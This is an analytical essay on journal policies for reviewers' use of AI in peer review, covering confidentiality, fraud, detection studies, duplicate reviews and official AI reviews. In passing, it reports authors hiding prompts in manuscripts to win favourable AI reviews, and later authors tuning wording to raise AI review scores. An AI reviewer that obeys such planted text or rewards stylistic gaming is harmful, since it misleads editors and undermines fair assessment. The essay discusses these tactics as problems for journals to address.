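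The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) leaves most of the choice to each journal. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers* tells reviewers to follow the journal's policy or ask permission before using AI, to keep the manuscript confidential, and to disclose what they used. The requirement to ask matters most at journals without a policy, where reviewers might otherwise assume that any use of AI is allowed.

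South Korea also has guidelines, which Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) listed in September as banning hidden prompts and restricting AI use. Some authors have hidden prompts in their manuscripts to get favourable AI reviews. ICML's organisers also used hidden prompts to catch reviewers using AI, so a ban that covered everyone, not just authors, would remove one of the best ways to enforce the restrictions on AI use.

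### How many journals have a rule

The best count of journals' rules comes from medicine, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Peer Review Among Top 100 Medical Journals* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024). According to AJMC's *How Medical Journals Are Grappling With AI in Peer Review* (2024), 78 of the 100 journals had guidance on AI in peer review; 46 banned it and 32 allowed limited use. Danford's *Guidance from leading medical journals mixed on AI use* (2024) puts the bans at 59%, which is their share of the 78 journals with guidance.

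Of the 78 policies, 71 (91%) barred reviewers from uploading manuscripts to AI tools. Only 46 journals banned AI outright, so at least 25 of the other 32 must have barred uploads too. Only 32% of the policies required reviewers to disclose AI use, perhaps because a journal that bans AI has little reason to ask about it.

These numbers are two years old, and the number of complete bans has probably fallen because Elsevier publishes *The Lancet* and other leading medical journals. Journal Metrics cites a 2026 analysis in the journal *Learned Publishing*, which found that 24.5% of high-impact journals revised their rules on AI in peer review between March and August 2025.

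### Would a tool that stores nothing solve the confidentiality problem?

Publishers' main reasons for their rules are confidentiality, accountability and expertise. Confidentiality is the most common reason, and whether using an AI tool breaches it depends on where the text goes.

Commenters on the Daily Nous post point out that users of public chatbots can often change a setting to stop the company from training models on their text. The philosopher Daniel Weltman replies that a reviewer who relies on this setting is trusting the company's security, technical competence and honesty on behalf of an author who never agreed to it.

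A contract that forbids an AI company from storing manuscripts or training on them reduces the risk considerably, but the two largest publishers disagree about whether reviewers may use tools with such protections. Springer Nature says in *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* that limited use of manuscript content in a secure or institution-approved tool "may be acceptable". Elsevier says that even a private tool is a third party. Elsevier is right that the reviewer still sends someone else's unpublished work to an outside company and can't check whether it honors the contract. But that is an objection to sharing the work without permission, and a journal could give permission by telling authors in advance which tools its reviewers may use.

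The confidentiality objection doesn't apply if the model runs on the reviewer's own computer. Another commenter, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, notes that anyone can download models such as Gemma or Qwen and run them this way, so nothing leaves the machine. Elsevier's ban covers any AI tool, so it forbids even this use, to which its stated reason doesn't apply. The philosopher Brian Weatherson goes further and treats confidentiality as largely separate from AI. Moving a review file between devices through cloud storage also exposes it to an outside company, whereas using AI on the device doesn't.

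Publishers themselves put manuscripts into software. PLOS may upload unpublished work to web-based tools when it checks submissions. Hoch admits that this can look hypocritical, but argues that a publisher can run such tools in a controlled environment where the text doesn't end up in training data. *Using AI in peer review with confidence* (Panda, 2026) reports that Elsevier is building AI for reviewers into its own editorial systems. Such tools, like Springer Nature's prototype, would avoid the confidentiality problem, so any limits on them will need a different justification.

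Discussing the JAMA Network's rules, Journal Metrics notes that disclosure can't undo a breach of confidentiality, because by the time a reviewer declares that they used an outside chatbot, the manuscript has already left the journal's control. Checking for AI can cause the same problem. Springer Nature warns that some AI detectors supplied by universities keep uploaded texts and train on them, which makes these detectors unsuitable for unpublished manuscripts.

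### Accountability and expertise

Accountability means somebody has to answer for the report. Elsevier's suggested disclosure has the reviewer take "full responsibility" for the assessment. A reviewer who has checked every point in an AI draft and can defend each one to the editor could sign that statement honestly. So accountability is a good reason to forbid reviewers from forwarding an AI report they haven't read, but not to forbid every report that began as an AI draft. Human reviewers are usually anonymous and unpaid, and they were never very accountable even before AI.

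One version of the argument from expertise is that AI isn't good enough. IOP Publishing tells reviewers that AI tools "lack higher-level reasoning and critical thinking", and *AI use by peer reviewers*, an earlier Springer Nature policy, warns of outdated knowledge and nonsensical output. Such blanket statements are much less convincing now, given how well AI reviews did in the Harvard and AAAI-26 comparisons. A narrower claim, that models are weaker at judging novelty and importance, still fits the evidence.

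The other version of the argument would hold even if AI reviews were excellent. An editor picks a reviewer for what that person knows. If the reviewer sends back an AI review, the editor has waited weeks for something they could have generated in minutes. A philosophy student quoted by Daily Nous made the same complaint as an author, after waiting months for a report that seemed to come from an LLM.

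Hoch also warns that AI could help paper mills manipulate peer review. Day found a suspected mill because it reused text. With an LLM, a mill could give every fake reviewer a differently worded report at almost no cost. Neither a secure tool nor a better model would remove that risk.

### Is undisclosed delegation fraud?

The Daily Nous post argues that submitting an AI-written review as one's own is fraud. An editor invites a particular person to review a paper, and by accepting, that person agrees to do it themselves. A reviewer who submitted a colleague's report as their own would be committing fraud, because they would be deceiving the editor about whose work it was. The post argues that submitting an AI system's report involves the same deception.

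The most developed reply comes from a commenter writing as R.R. Urmason, who argues that reviewers should use the most reliable way to find errors that the journal allows, and that this is sometimes a human expert working with AI. On this view, the comparison with a colleague fails because AI is a tool, like a calculator or a plagiarism checker, and the reviewer still makes the final judgement.

Urmason's argument is a good defence of AI-assisted reviews, because a reviewer who checks a proof with software has still reviewed the paper. It does not defend AI-written reviews, because it depends on the reviewer's judgement, and a reviewer who forwards a chatbot's verdict has not made one. A commenter called P.D. also rejects the argument's starting point, saying that the editor is consulting an expert, and that an expert who thinks another method would work better should decline and recommend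 that method.

Delegating a review is fraud only if the reviewer deceives the editor about it. Journals already treat human help this way. PLOS lets reviewers get help from other people if they name them, and IOP Publishing permits co-reviewing. A reviewer who openly submitted an AI-written review would break most publishers' rules but wouldn't deceive anyone.

Partial delegation is harder to judge. One commenter, a referee who had twice seen suspicious reports by fellow reviewers, guessed that those reviewers had skimmed the paper, decided it was publishable and had an LLM supply the details. If so, they made the recommendation themselves but would still have misled the editor by presenting the LLM's reasons as their own.

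A ban may be the better rule even if AI helps some reviewers. Weatherson compares a ban to a speed limit, which applies even to people who could safely drive faster. If journals allowed AI for double-checking, some reviewers would end up letting it write the report, and average quality might fall. Urmason answers that lazy reviewers would have written poor reports anyway, so an unenforceable ban mostly stops conscientious reviewers from using AI. Who is right depends on how reviewers respond to a ban.

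### What happened when cancer journals banned AI

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) banned its reviewers from using generative AI in late 2023. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector on 29,544 reviewer comments submitted to ten AACR journals from 2021 to 2024. It flagged only four of the 12,908 comments from before ChatGPT, so false positives can't explain much of the later increase. Detections began to rise in early 2023, fell from 46 to 34 in the quarter when the ban took effect, and then rose again. In 2024, the detector flagged 348 of 7,211 comments (4.8%), an average of 87 a quarter, or about two and a half times the number in the quarter when the ban took effect.

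The abstract describes the initial fall as more than 50%, and Nature's *AI tool detects LLM-generated text in research papers and peer reviews* repeated the 50% figure. But a fall from 46 to 34 is only 26%. The larger figure might refer to the share of reviews rather than their number, but then that quarter would have had to include almost 50% more reviews than the previous one. The journals' volume was otherwise steady at roughly 1,800 to 1,900 reviews a quarter.

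Even the 26% drop may be partly due to chance. If nothing had changed between the two quarters, counts this small would still differ by 12 or more about one time in five. But detections had been rising, so without the ban the second count might have been well above 46. Evanko and Di Natale had no similar journals without a ban for comparison, so they can't say how many AI-written reviews the rule prevented, either at first or later.

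AI use might have grown even faster without the ban, so HighWire Press' *AI and Peer Review* went too far when it called the ban ineffective in the heading of its account of the study. The data also can't show that bans simply make AI use less visible, as RST Journal concluded. The rise after the ban was in detected use, and the detector couldn't count reviewers who disguised their AI text. It also couldn't distinguish a fully generated review from one that a reviewer had only translated or edited with AI.

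The ICML experiment is better evidence, since the organisers assigned the rules at random. Pangram's software classified 51.8% of reviews under the ban as something other than human-written, compared with 64.6% under the rule that allowed limited help. The ban cut detected AI use by about a fifth. ICML had also warned reviewers that it might reject their own papers, a threat most journals can't make, so a journal's ban might achieve less.

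### Reviewers who disclosed AI use

The JAMA Network began asking reviewers about AI in 2023. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues examined the answers given at 13 of its journals from September 2023 to May 2025. Very few reviewers disclosed any use. The highest rate at any journal was 0.9%, at *JAMA Network Open*, and the highest for any country was 2.7%, among reviewers from the United Kingdom. In the Frontiers survey, 31% of researchers in North America said they used AI for peer review. The survey counted people who had ever used it, while the JAMA figures count declarations, but under-reporting probably accounts for much of the gap. Perlis and colleagues think reviewers may not have disclosed AI use because the journals' guidance forbade it.

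Reviewers who disclosed AI use returned their reports in 12.6 days on average, compared with 11.8 for the others. The difference is trivial, given a standard deviation of about eight days in both groups. There is no sign that AI use got reports to editors sooner, but the study didn't measure how many hours reviewers worked. Editors rated the two groups' reports similarly, according to RST Journal, though the published abstract gives no figures for the ratings. RST Journal infers that editors often can't recognise AI-assisted reviews by their quality. Similar ratings don't establish that, because an editor might spot the AI text and still find the report useful.

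The comparison is also weak evidence about secret use. People who admit to using AI may be unusually careful, or may have used it only for grammar, and the other group must include some who used it without disclosing it. At the AACR journals, where a detector rather than the reviewer identified the AI text, editors gave slightly lower ratings to reviews that contained it. Neither study tracked whether editors made better or worse decisions about the papers.

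A disclosure rule can even protect reviewers who hide their use of AI. Nesseler's chief editor treated two suspicious reports as genuine because neither reviewer had ticked the box to disclose AI use. Disclosure rates are below 1%, so an unticked box is almost no evidence that a reviewer worked without AI.

### Sanctions, and why editors hesitate

If a reviewer misuses AI, a journal can discard the review, stop inviting the reviewer, or do both. IOP Publishing may disregard some or all of the review. PLOS can leave the comments out of the decision letter, bar the reviewer and inform the reviewer's employer. If the problem comes to light after publication, PLOS can also correct or retract the paper, even if nobody doubts its contents, so the authors could lose a publication because of what the reviewer did.

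A ban on reviewing is a mild punishment for someone who was trying to avoid the work, which is unpaid. Reporting the reviewer to their employer is more serious, but a journal would want strong proof first. ICML could reject offenders' own papers because its reviewers were also submitting to the conference, but a journal's reviewer may have no paper under consideration there.

A Daily Nous commenter proposed a tougher penalty that would require reputable journals to share data on authors and reviewers. Anyone suspected of breaking a journal's AI policy could explain themselves, and if a majority of the journal's editors still found against them, every journal in the group would refuse their papers. Others objected that a false accusation could ruin a career, and that researchers might protect themselves by never reviewing again. Weltman doubted that researchers would stop reviewing, arguing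 that it already brings so little personal benefit that people who do it must have other motives.

Editors who are short of reviewers have a more immediate reason to hold back. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 reports a year and about 12% are AI-written, as at *Nature Communications* in 2025. Replacing those 120 reports would take about 540 extra invitations at ScholarOne's rate of 4.5 invitations per acceptance. The journal would also lose up to 120 people who had been willing to review. Keeping a passable report and giving it little weight is much easier, and may be what editors at *Organization Science* did.

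Doubt about the evidence adds to the reluctance. The referee who had seen two suspicious reports did not tell the first journal and was still hesitating to tell the second, because they feared smearing a colleague on indirect evidence. Another commenter, who isn't a native English speaker, uses AI to proofread every report and expects that some of them sound like AI. *Death of a reviewer or death of peer review integrity* argues that journals need transparent procedures for investigating such allegations as well as policies, and should exclude reviewers who break the rules. But Journal Metrics finds that almost no medical journal has anything like ICML's means of detection.

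One of IOP Publishing's rules allows the publisher to disregard any review that shows no meaningful engagement with the paper and, in serious cases, to treat the review as misconduct. To apply the rule, an editor has to compare the review with the manuscript, but doesn't have to prove who or what wrote it.

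## What can a journal do about AI-written reviews?

An editor who receives two identical reviews of one paper should hold both back until they know where the text came from. COPE's guidance covers checking reviewers' identities, asking for an explanation and inviting more reviewers. The other steps, including holding the reviews back, are inferences from the purpose of a second review. To make such cases rarer, journals can enforce a ban on AI, accept disclosed use, run an AI review themselves, give reviewers an approved tool or reduce the number of papers that need reviewing.

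### Handling two identical reviews

The closest precedent is a case that an editor-in-chief took to the COPE Forum, where members discuss difficult cases. According to COPE, two of the four reports on a submission shared much of their text word for word, and both recommended rejection. They arrived within five days of each other, from reviewers in different countries who shared a native language other than English. Both reviewers denied discussing the paper with anyone. They attributed the overlap to a checklist they had written while editing a special issue together. One added that both reports contained some expressions that are common in their native language but unusual in English.

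The Forum thought this could be true, partly because the other two reviews made similar points and recommendations. It left the decision to the editor. An editor whose only two reports are identical has no other reviews to check them against and needs to investigate further.

The editor can start with the journal's own records, since a log may show that someone uploaded one file twice. If it doesn't, the editor can compare the texts. The Forum suggested running plagiarism-detection software on the reports and the special issue. It matters which passages match, because a shared checklist explains identical headings and general phrases, but not two identical sentences about why patients dropped out of this trial. The software must not keep what it scans, because the reports reveal the contents of an unpublished paper.

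Next, the editor should verify both reviewers' identities. An impostor can answer an email sent to the address on file, so COPE's flowchart for editors, *Peer review manipulation suspected during the peer review process* (2018), recommends finding another address independently, for example in the person's publications. The editor then asks whether the reviewer also uses the address the journal has, and whether they can describe the manuscript. If the name seems genuine but the address is suspicious, COPE advises suspending the review process and asking whoever suggested the reviewer to explain. If the authors seem to be responsible and have no satisfactory explanation, COPE advises rejecting the manuscript.

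If both reviewers are real, the editor should write to each separately and ask how they prepared the report and whether another person or any software helped. An open question is better than an accusation, since one reviewer may have copied the other's report without the other knowing. The editor can also ask about something the report doesn't cover, such as which objection would remain if the authors ran the analysis the reviewer requested. A good answer proves little, because a chatbot could write one, but a reviewer who can't answer at all probably didn't read the paper.

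The editor should count two identical reviews as one report at most, whatever the explanation, and as none if neither reviewer can defend the contents. Counting the copy can make the decision worse even when there is a third, independent report. Suppose each report's score has an error variance of σ². Averaging all three scores gives the copied text two-thirds of the weight, so the average has an error variance of (4/9 + 1/9)σ², or about 0.56σ². Dropping the duplicate reduces this to 0.5σ².

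The editor then needs another reviewer, ideally one who doesn't work closely with either of the first two and reports before seeing their reviews. At ScholarOne's acceptance rate of 22%, five simultaneous invitations have a 71% chance of getting at least one reviewer if people decide independently, and ten have a 92% chance. Heckner Swain (2026), in *Peer Review Triage*, warns that people who feel treated as "an endlessly renewable resource" are the most likely to stop agreeing to review, so it may be better to ask a member of the editorial board than a tenth outside reviewer.

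Finally, the authors need to know which points to answer. According to COPE's newsletter *New guidance 'Editing peer reviews'*, editors should not alter a reviewer's meaning, so they shouldn't quietly rewrite a bad report into a sensible one. They can send it with a letter that marks each point as required, optional or not needing a reply.

An editor who doesn't trust the report may prefer to leave it out. COPE's committee was most concerned about editors who withhold a review because they disagree with it, so the editor should record that the report was left out because of its doubtful origin. The Forum suggested that the journal could keep inviting the two reviewers but monitor and score their reports. That is sensible when misconduct is suspected but unproven, but not when a reviewer has used a fake identity.

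### Banning AI for reviewers but not for authors

In November 2025, Munger hosted a meeting of journal editors from political science, communication science and sociology. It led to *Peer Review 2027*, a preprint that Munger and eight co-authors posted in January 2026. The preprint describes four possible futures. Two of them are called "Let it Rip" and "Shut It Down", according to *Peer Review* (2026), an unverified AI-generated review of the preprint. A third would reserve AI for editors and reviewers. The editors favour a fourth, in which authors may use AI and people put more effort into judging the results.

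In a post also titled *Peer Review 2027*, Munger explains that the editors asked whether each future would be desirable and whether it would be stable. A rule is unstable if people gain by breaking it. Authors who use AI can publish more than those who abstain, so each author gains by using it whatever the others do, unless the journal can catch them. Munger contrasts AI use with plagiarism, which a journal can prove by finding the original text.

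The same reasoning creates a problem for the editors' plan to limit AI more strictly for reviewers than for authors. Reviewers also gain by delegating work to AI and are no easier to catch than authors. If delegating a review saves *h* hours and the journal detects it with probability *d*, the penalty must be worse than losing *h*/*d* hours to deter someone who cares only about time. With 4.5 hours saved and a one in 20 chance of detection, the threshold is 90 hours. Losing future invitations to do unpaid work is not that severe, but losing a conference paper, as at ICML, could be.

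Munger proposes devoting more resources and prestige to evaluation, so that researchers have better reasons to do it well. A journal can also ban AI-written reviews. A ban tells reviewers what the editor expects, and many reviewers follow rules without calculating their odds of being caught. But a journal that relies on a ban has to pay for detection and replace the reviewers it loses, and it still can't reliably tell a report that a reviewer polished with AI from one that AI wrote.

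### Disclosed use, and a test that doesn't depend on honesty

An easier option is to allow AI if the reviewer discloses it and takes responsibility for the report, as Springer Nature does for some uses. Heckner Swain estimates that only about 20% of journals have any policy on AI in peer review, so this would be new for most of them. The main objection is that few reviewers disclose AI use. At the JAMA Network's journals, the highest disclosure rate was 0.9%.

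Gans proposes a method that would work even if referees hid their AI use. The editor has an LLM write a report on the paper, then uses an LLM to identify what each referee's report adds to the LLM's report. The editor gives more weight to referees who add more. Referees could use AI as they liked, but would get credit only for judgement "above and beyond what can be AI-generated".

Checking a referee's report against one from the editor's LLM would expose pasted AI text only if both reports raised the same points, and different models often don't. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, AI reviewers from different companies shared only about a fifth of their criticisms, so the other four-fifths of a pasted report could pass for the referee's own. Using baseline reports from several models would catch more of it but cost more.

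A new comment isn't necessarily useful either, since a mistaken objection that no LLM would raise counts as an addition. A specialist can also help without adding a new problem. If the AI report lists 20 problems and the specialist writes that only the third matters, the editor learns which one to act on. Gans wants the software to look for added insights as well as comments, so a good version might credit the specialist for this. The editor would still have to compare the referees' reports with each other, because two copies of one expert's text would both score well.

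### An official AI review

Bhargava and colleagues propose that the journal itself produce the AI review and show it to everyone involved. Their article appeared in *Management Science*, where submissions rose by 22% in a year, to 5,735 in 2025. Under their proposal, an AI system set up for the journal would review every paper on arrival. The authors would then write a short response or withdraw, but could not revise the manuscript at this stage. Human reviewers would receive the manuscript, the AI review and the response. The AI review would cover only matters on which the journal had tested the system, such as methods or clarity, and would not recommend acceptance or rejection.

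The AAAI-26 trial showed that labelled AI reviews are feasible on a large scale, though authors did not have to respond to them. Bhargava and colleagues' main argument is about "shadow AI", their term for reviewers' hidden use of chatbots. If two reviewers secretly consult similar models, their errors become correlated and the editor can't tell by how much. An official AI review also correlates reviewers' errors, but the journal can measure the effect by withholding the review from randomly chosen reviewers. Bhargava and colleagues concede that some reviewers would still consult their own chatbots.

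The benefit depends on how much weight reviewers give the official review. With *A* and *B* again as the error variances of the AI review and of the reviewers' own averaged opinions, the most accurate estimate gives the AI review this weight:

*w* = *B* / (*A* + *B*)

In their example of two assisted reviewers replacing three unassisted ones, *A* is 1.54 and *B* is 0.57, so the best weight is 27%. The two reviewers give a better estimate than the three at weights between about 10% and 44%, and a worse one outside that range.

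A journal can't directly control how much weight reviewers give an AI review. Bhargava and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Liel and Zalmanson in which people often adopted an AI system's wrong recommendations, even on tasks they could do perfectly without help. One reason was that they felt uncomfortable disagreeing with a system an institution had endorsed, and a journal that issued an AI review would be endorsing it in a similar way. The journal could withhold the AI review from one of the reviewers on each paper, so that the editor would get at least one opinion the AI review hadn't influenced, but that reviewer would miss out on any time the AI review saves.

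King and Worthington discuss a bolder policy, though they acknowledge "concerning downsides" to using AI reviews. As Turner describes it, the journal would publish an official review prompt. Authors would run it on their paper, revise as often as they liked, and submit the final AI review with a letter explaining any remaining disagreements. The editor would read these alongside a second AI review generated with a private prompt, consult human reviewers on hard cases, and make the decision.

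This could save far more reviewing time than Bhargava and colleagues' plan, since many papers would need no human reviewer. But the Harvard comparison doesn't show that this would work, because it didn't test which reviews help an editor choose papers.

Turner had argued for a more cautious approach in a March 2026 paper with Agnieszka Swiatecka-Urban and Arjun Krishnan. They proposed that AI check quality and consistency while people judge novelty and feasibility. After the Harvard result, Turner thinks this may be a little too conservative for feedback to authors, though not for editorial decisions. Authors can also get AI feedback themselves without waiting for journals to change. Paul Bloom, who edits *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, gave Claude a paper that had already gone to a journal. Claude recommended rejection and two more studies, and Bloom wished he had used it earlier.

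*Don't Build a Better Fax Machine* (2026), a commentary on Bhargava and colleagues' article, objects that their plan preserves a system designed for printed journals. It suggests publishing every submitted paper, with its data and code, and leaving quality control to open debate afterwards. AI agents would help readers find papers worth their time. Journals would no longer have to recruit referees, and if comments were public, anyone could spot two identical ones. But readers would have to do the checking, and many papers might get none. The commentary accepts that the number of papers someone had published would no longer be a strong sign of quality.

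### An approved tool for reviewers

Publishers can also give reviewers a secure AI tool and still have them write the report, a principle Springer Nature calls "human first, AI second". Springer Nature announced its prototype with Google DeepMind in a press release dated 26 October 2026. Universo Abierto's *Springer Nature y Google DeepMind anuncian una colaboración de investigación* (2026), a Spanish university library's summary, lists the planned functions: searching long texts, examining figures, navigating complex manuscripts and identifying passages that need closer attention.

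The press release contains no results on accuracy, time saved or the quality of reviews. Small journals may not be able to afford to develop and run such a tool. The tool can't stop a reviewer from having another chatbot write the report, and even reviewers who use it as intended may become less independent of one another. If it flags the same three passages for everyone, they may all study those, skim the rest and miss the same flaws. Springer Nature could test this by planting errors in passages the tool doesn't flag and comparing reviewers who use it with reviewers who don't.

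### Reducing the number of papers

All these options are ways to get more or better reviews from the same people. Journals could instead try to reduce the number of reviews they need. In Bhargava and colleagues' queue model, a journal that can handle 100 papers a month halves its average time per paper if monthly submissions fall from 95 to 90.

Editors already reject more papers without review. Heckner Swain reports that editors desk-rejected about 2.5 papers for every one they accepted in 2025, up from 1.7 in 2022, but can't say whether the editors have become more selective or are just overwhelmed. Munger and the other editors suggest submission fees, with exemptions for authors who can't afford them. A limit on how many papers an author can submit in a year or have under review at once would be a stronger measure. The editors don't yet endorse limits because limits could hold back good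 research as well as bad. A limit at a single journal might also just send the extra papers elsewhere.

Reviewers themselves can reduce the demand for reviews. Those who sign the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* decline to review papers whose prose appears to be mostly AI-generated. They acknowledge that AI prose is an imperfect sign of how involved the authors were, but they aim to push journals to get better assurances from authors before sending papers out for review. Until journals do this, an editor who still wants such a paper reviewed has to send more invitations, and authors who used AI only to improve their English may wait longer for a decision.

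University presses addressed the problem of volume in a charter launched during University Press Week (9 to 13 November 2026) and hosted by the Association of University Presses (AUPresses, 2026). The charter's founders invite signatories to show what they have done to put quality and integrity above volume, keep human judgement at the centre of their work and support fair recognition for peer review. The founders' announcement, *University Presses Unite as AI and Financial Pressures Threaten Scholarly Publishing* (Society for Scholarly Publishing, 2026), gives 108 signatories in 26 countries, while AUPresses gives 138 in 31.

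One of the announcement's six commitments is to develop "responsible approaches to artificial intelligence", but none specifies what a reviewer may do with an LLM. Any effect on AI-written reviews would therefore be indirect. Presses that put quality above volume might send fewer weak papers to reviewers, and better recognition for reviewing might persuade more researchers to do it carefully. Presses can't achieve much of this alone, because universities decide whether reviewing counts towards promotion. Albanese (2026) reports in *Facing Uncertainty, University Press 'Charter' Calls for a Commitment to Scholarly Publishing* that several British presses plan to work with others to approach funders, universities and policymakers.

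### If every journal used the same model

An official AI review might work well at one journal but cause problems if every journal used the same model. Authors usually send a rejected paper to another journal, where new reviewers can catch what the first ones missed. If both journals used the same model, the second AI review would probably miss the same flaws as the first.

If journals used the same model, a paper would also face the same unfair objections wherever it was submitted. If each of three independent systems has a 30% chance of wrongly condemning a sound but unusual study, the chance that all three do so is 2.7%. With a single model that always gives the same verdict, the chance is 30%. Real models vary somewhat from run to run, so the true figure would lie between the two. Bhargava and colleagues recognise that AI reviews could favour safe, incremental work. They expect human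 reviewers to go on judging novelty for themselves, but want journals to test this with experiments.

Using different models at different journals would help, since the systems in Litvak's test together caught many more planted errors than the best one did alone. But they all missed the same seven omissions, so using different models wouldn't be enough.

A single model would also be easier for authors to exploit. Suppose an author writes ten versions of a paper that differ only in wording, and differences in wording shift the model's score with a standard deviation of half a point. On average, the best version will score about 0.77 points above the mean of the ten. The author keeps that advantage if the journal uses the same model with the same instructions, but on average loses it if the journal uses a model whose scores respond to wording in unrelated ways.

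There is some evidence that authors could tune a paper to an AI reviewer. Baumann and colleagues found that having an LLM rewrite a paper can raise its AI review scores through style rather than scientific substance. Bhargava and colleagues, who cite this finding, accept that some tuning is welcome, since an author who adds a missing description of the sample to satisfy the software has improved the paper. Still, they lean towards keeping the journal's AI reviewer from authors until submission, whereas the policy King and Worthington discuss depends on giving authors the prompt. That policy also has a second, private prompt, which offers some protection, but less if both prompts run on the same model, because wording that raises one score may raise the other.

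Bhargava and colleagues also suggest changing the prompts and criteria over time, and looking for papers where the AI review and the human reviewers disagree unusually strongly. That comparison works only if some of the human reviewers formed their opinions without AI.
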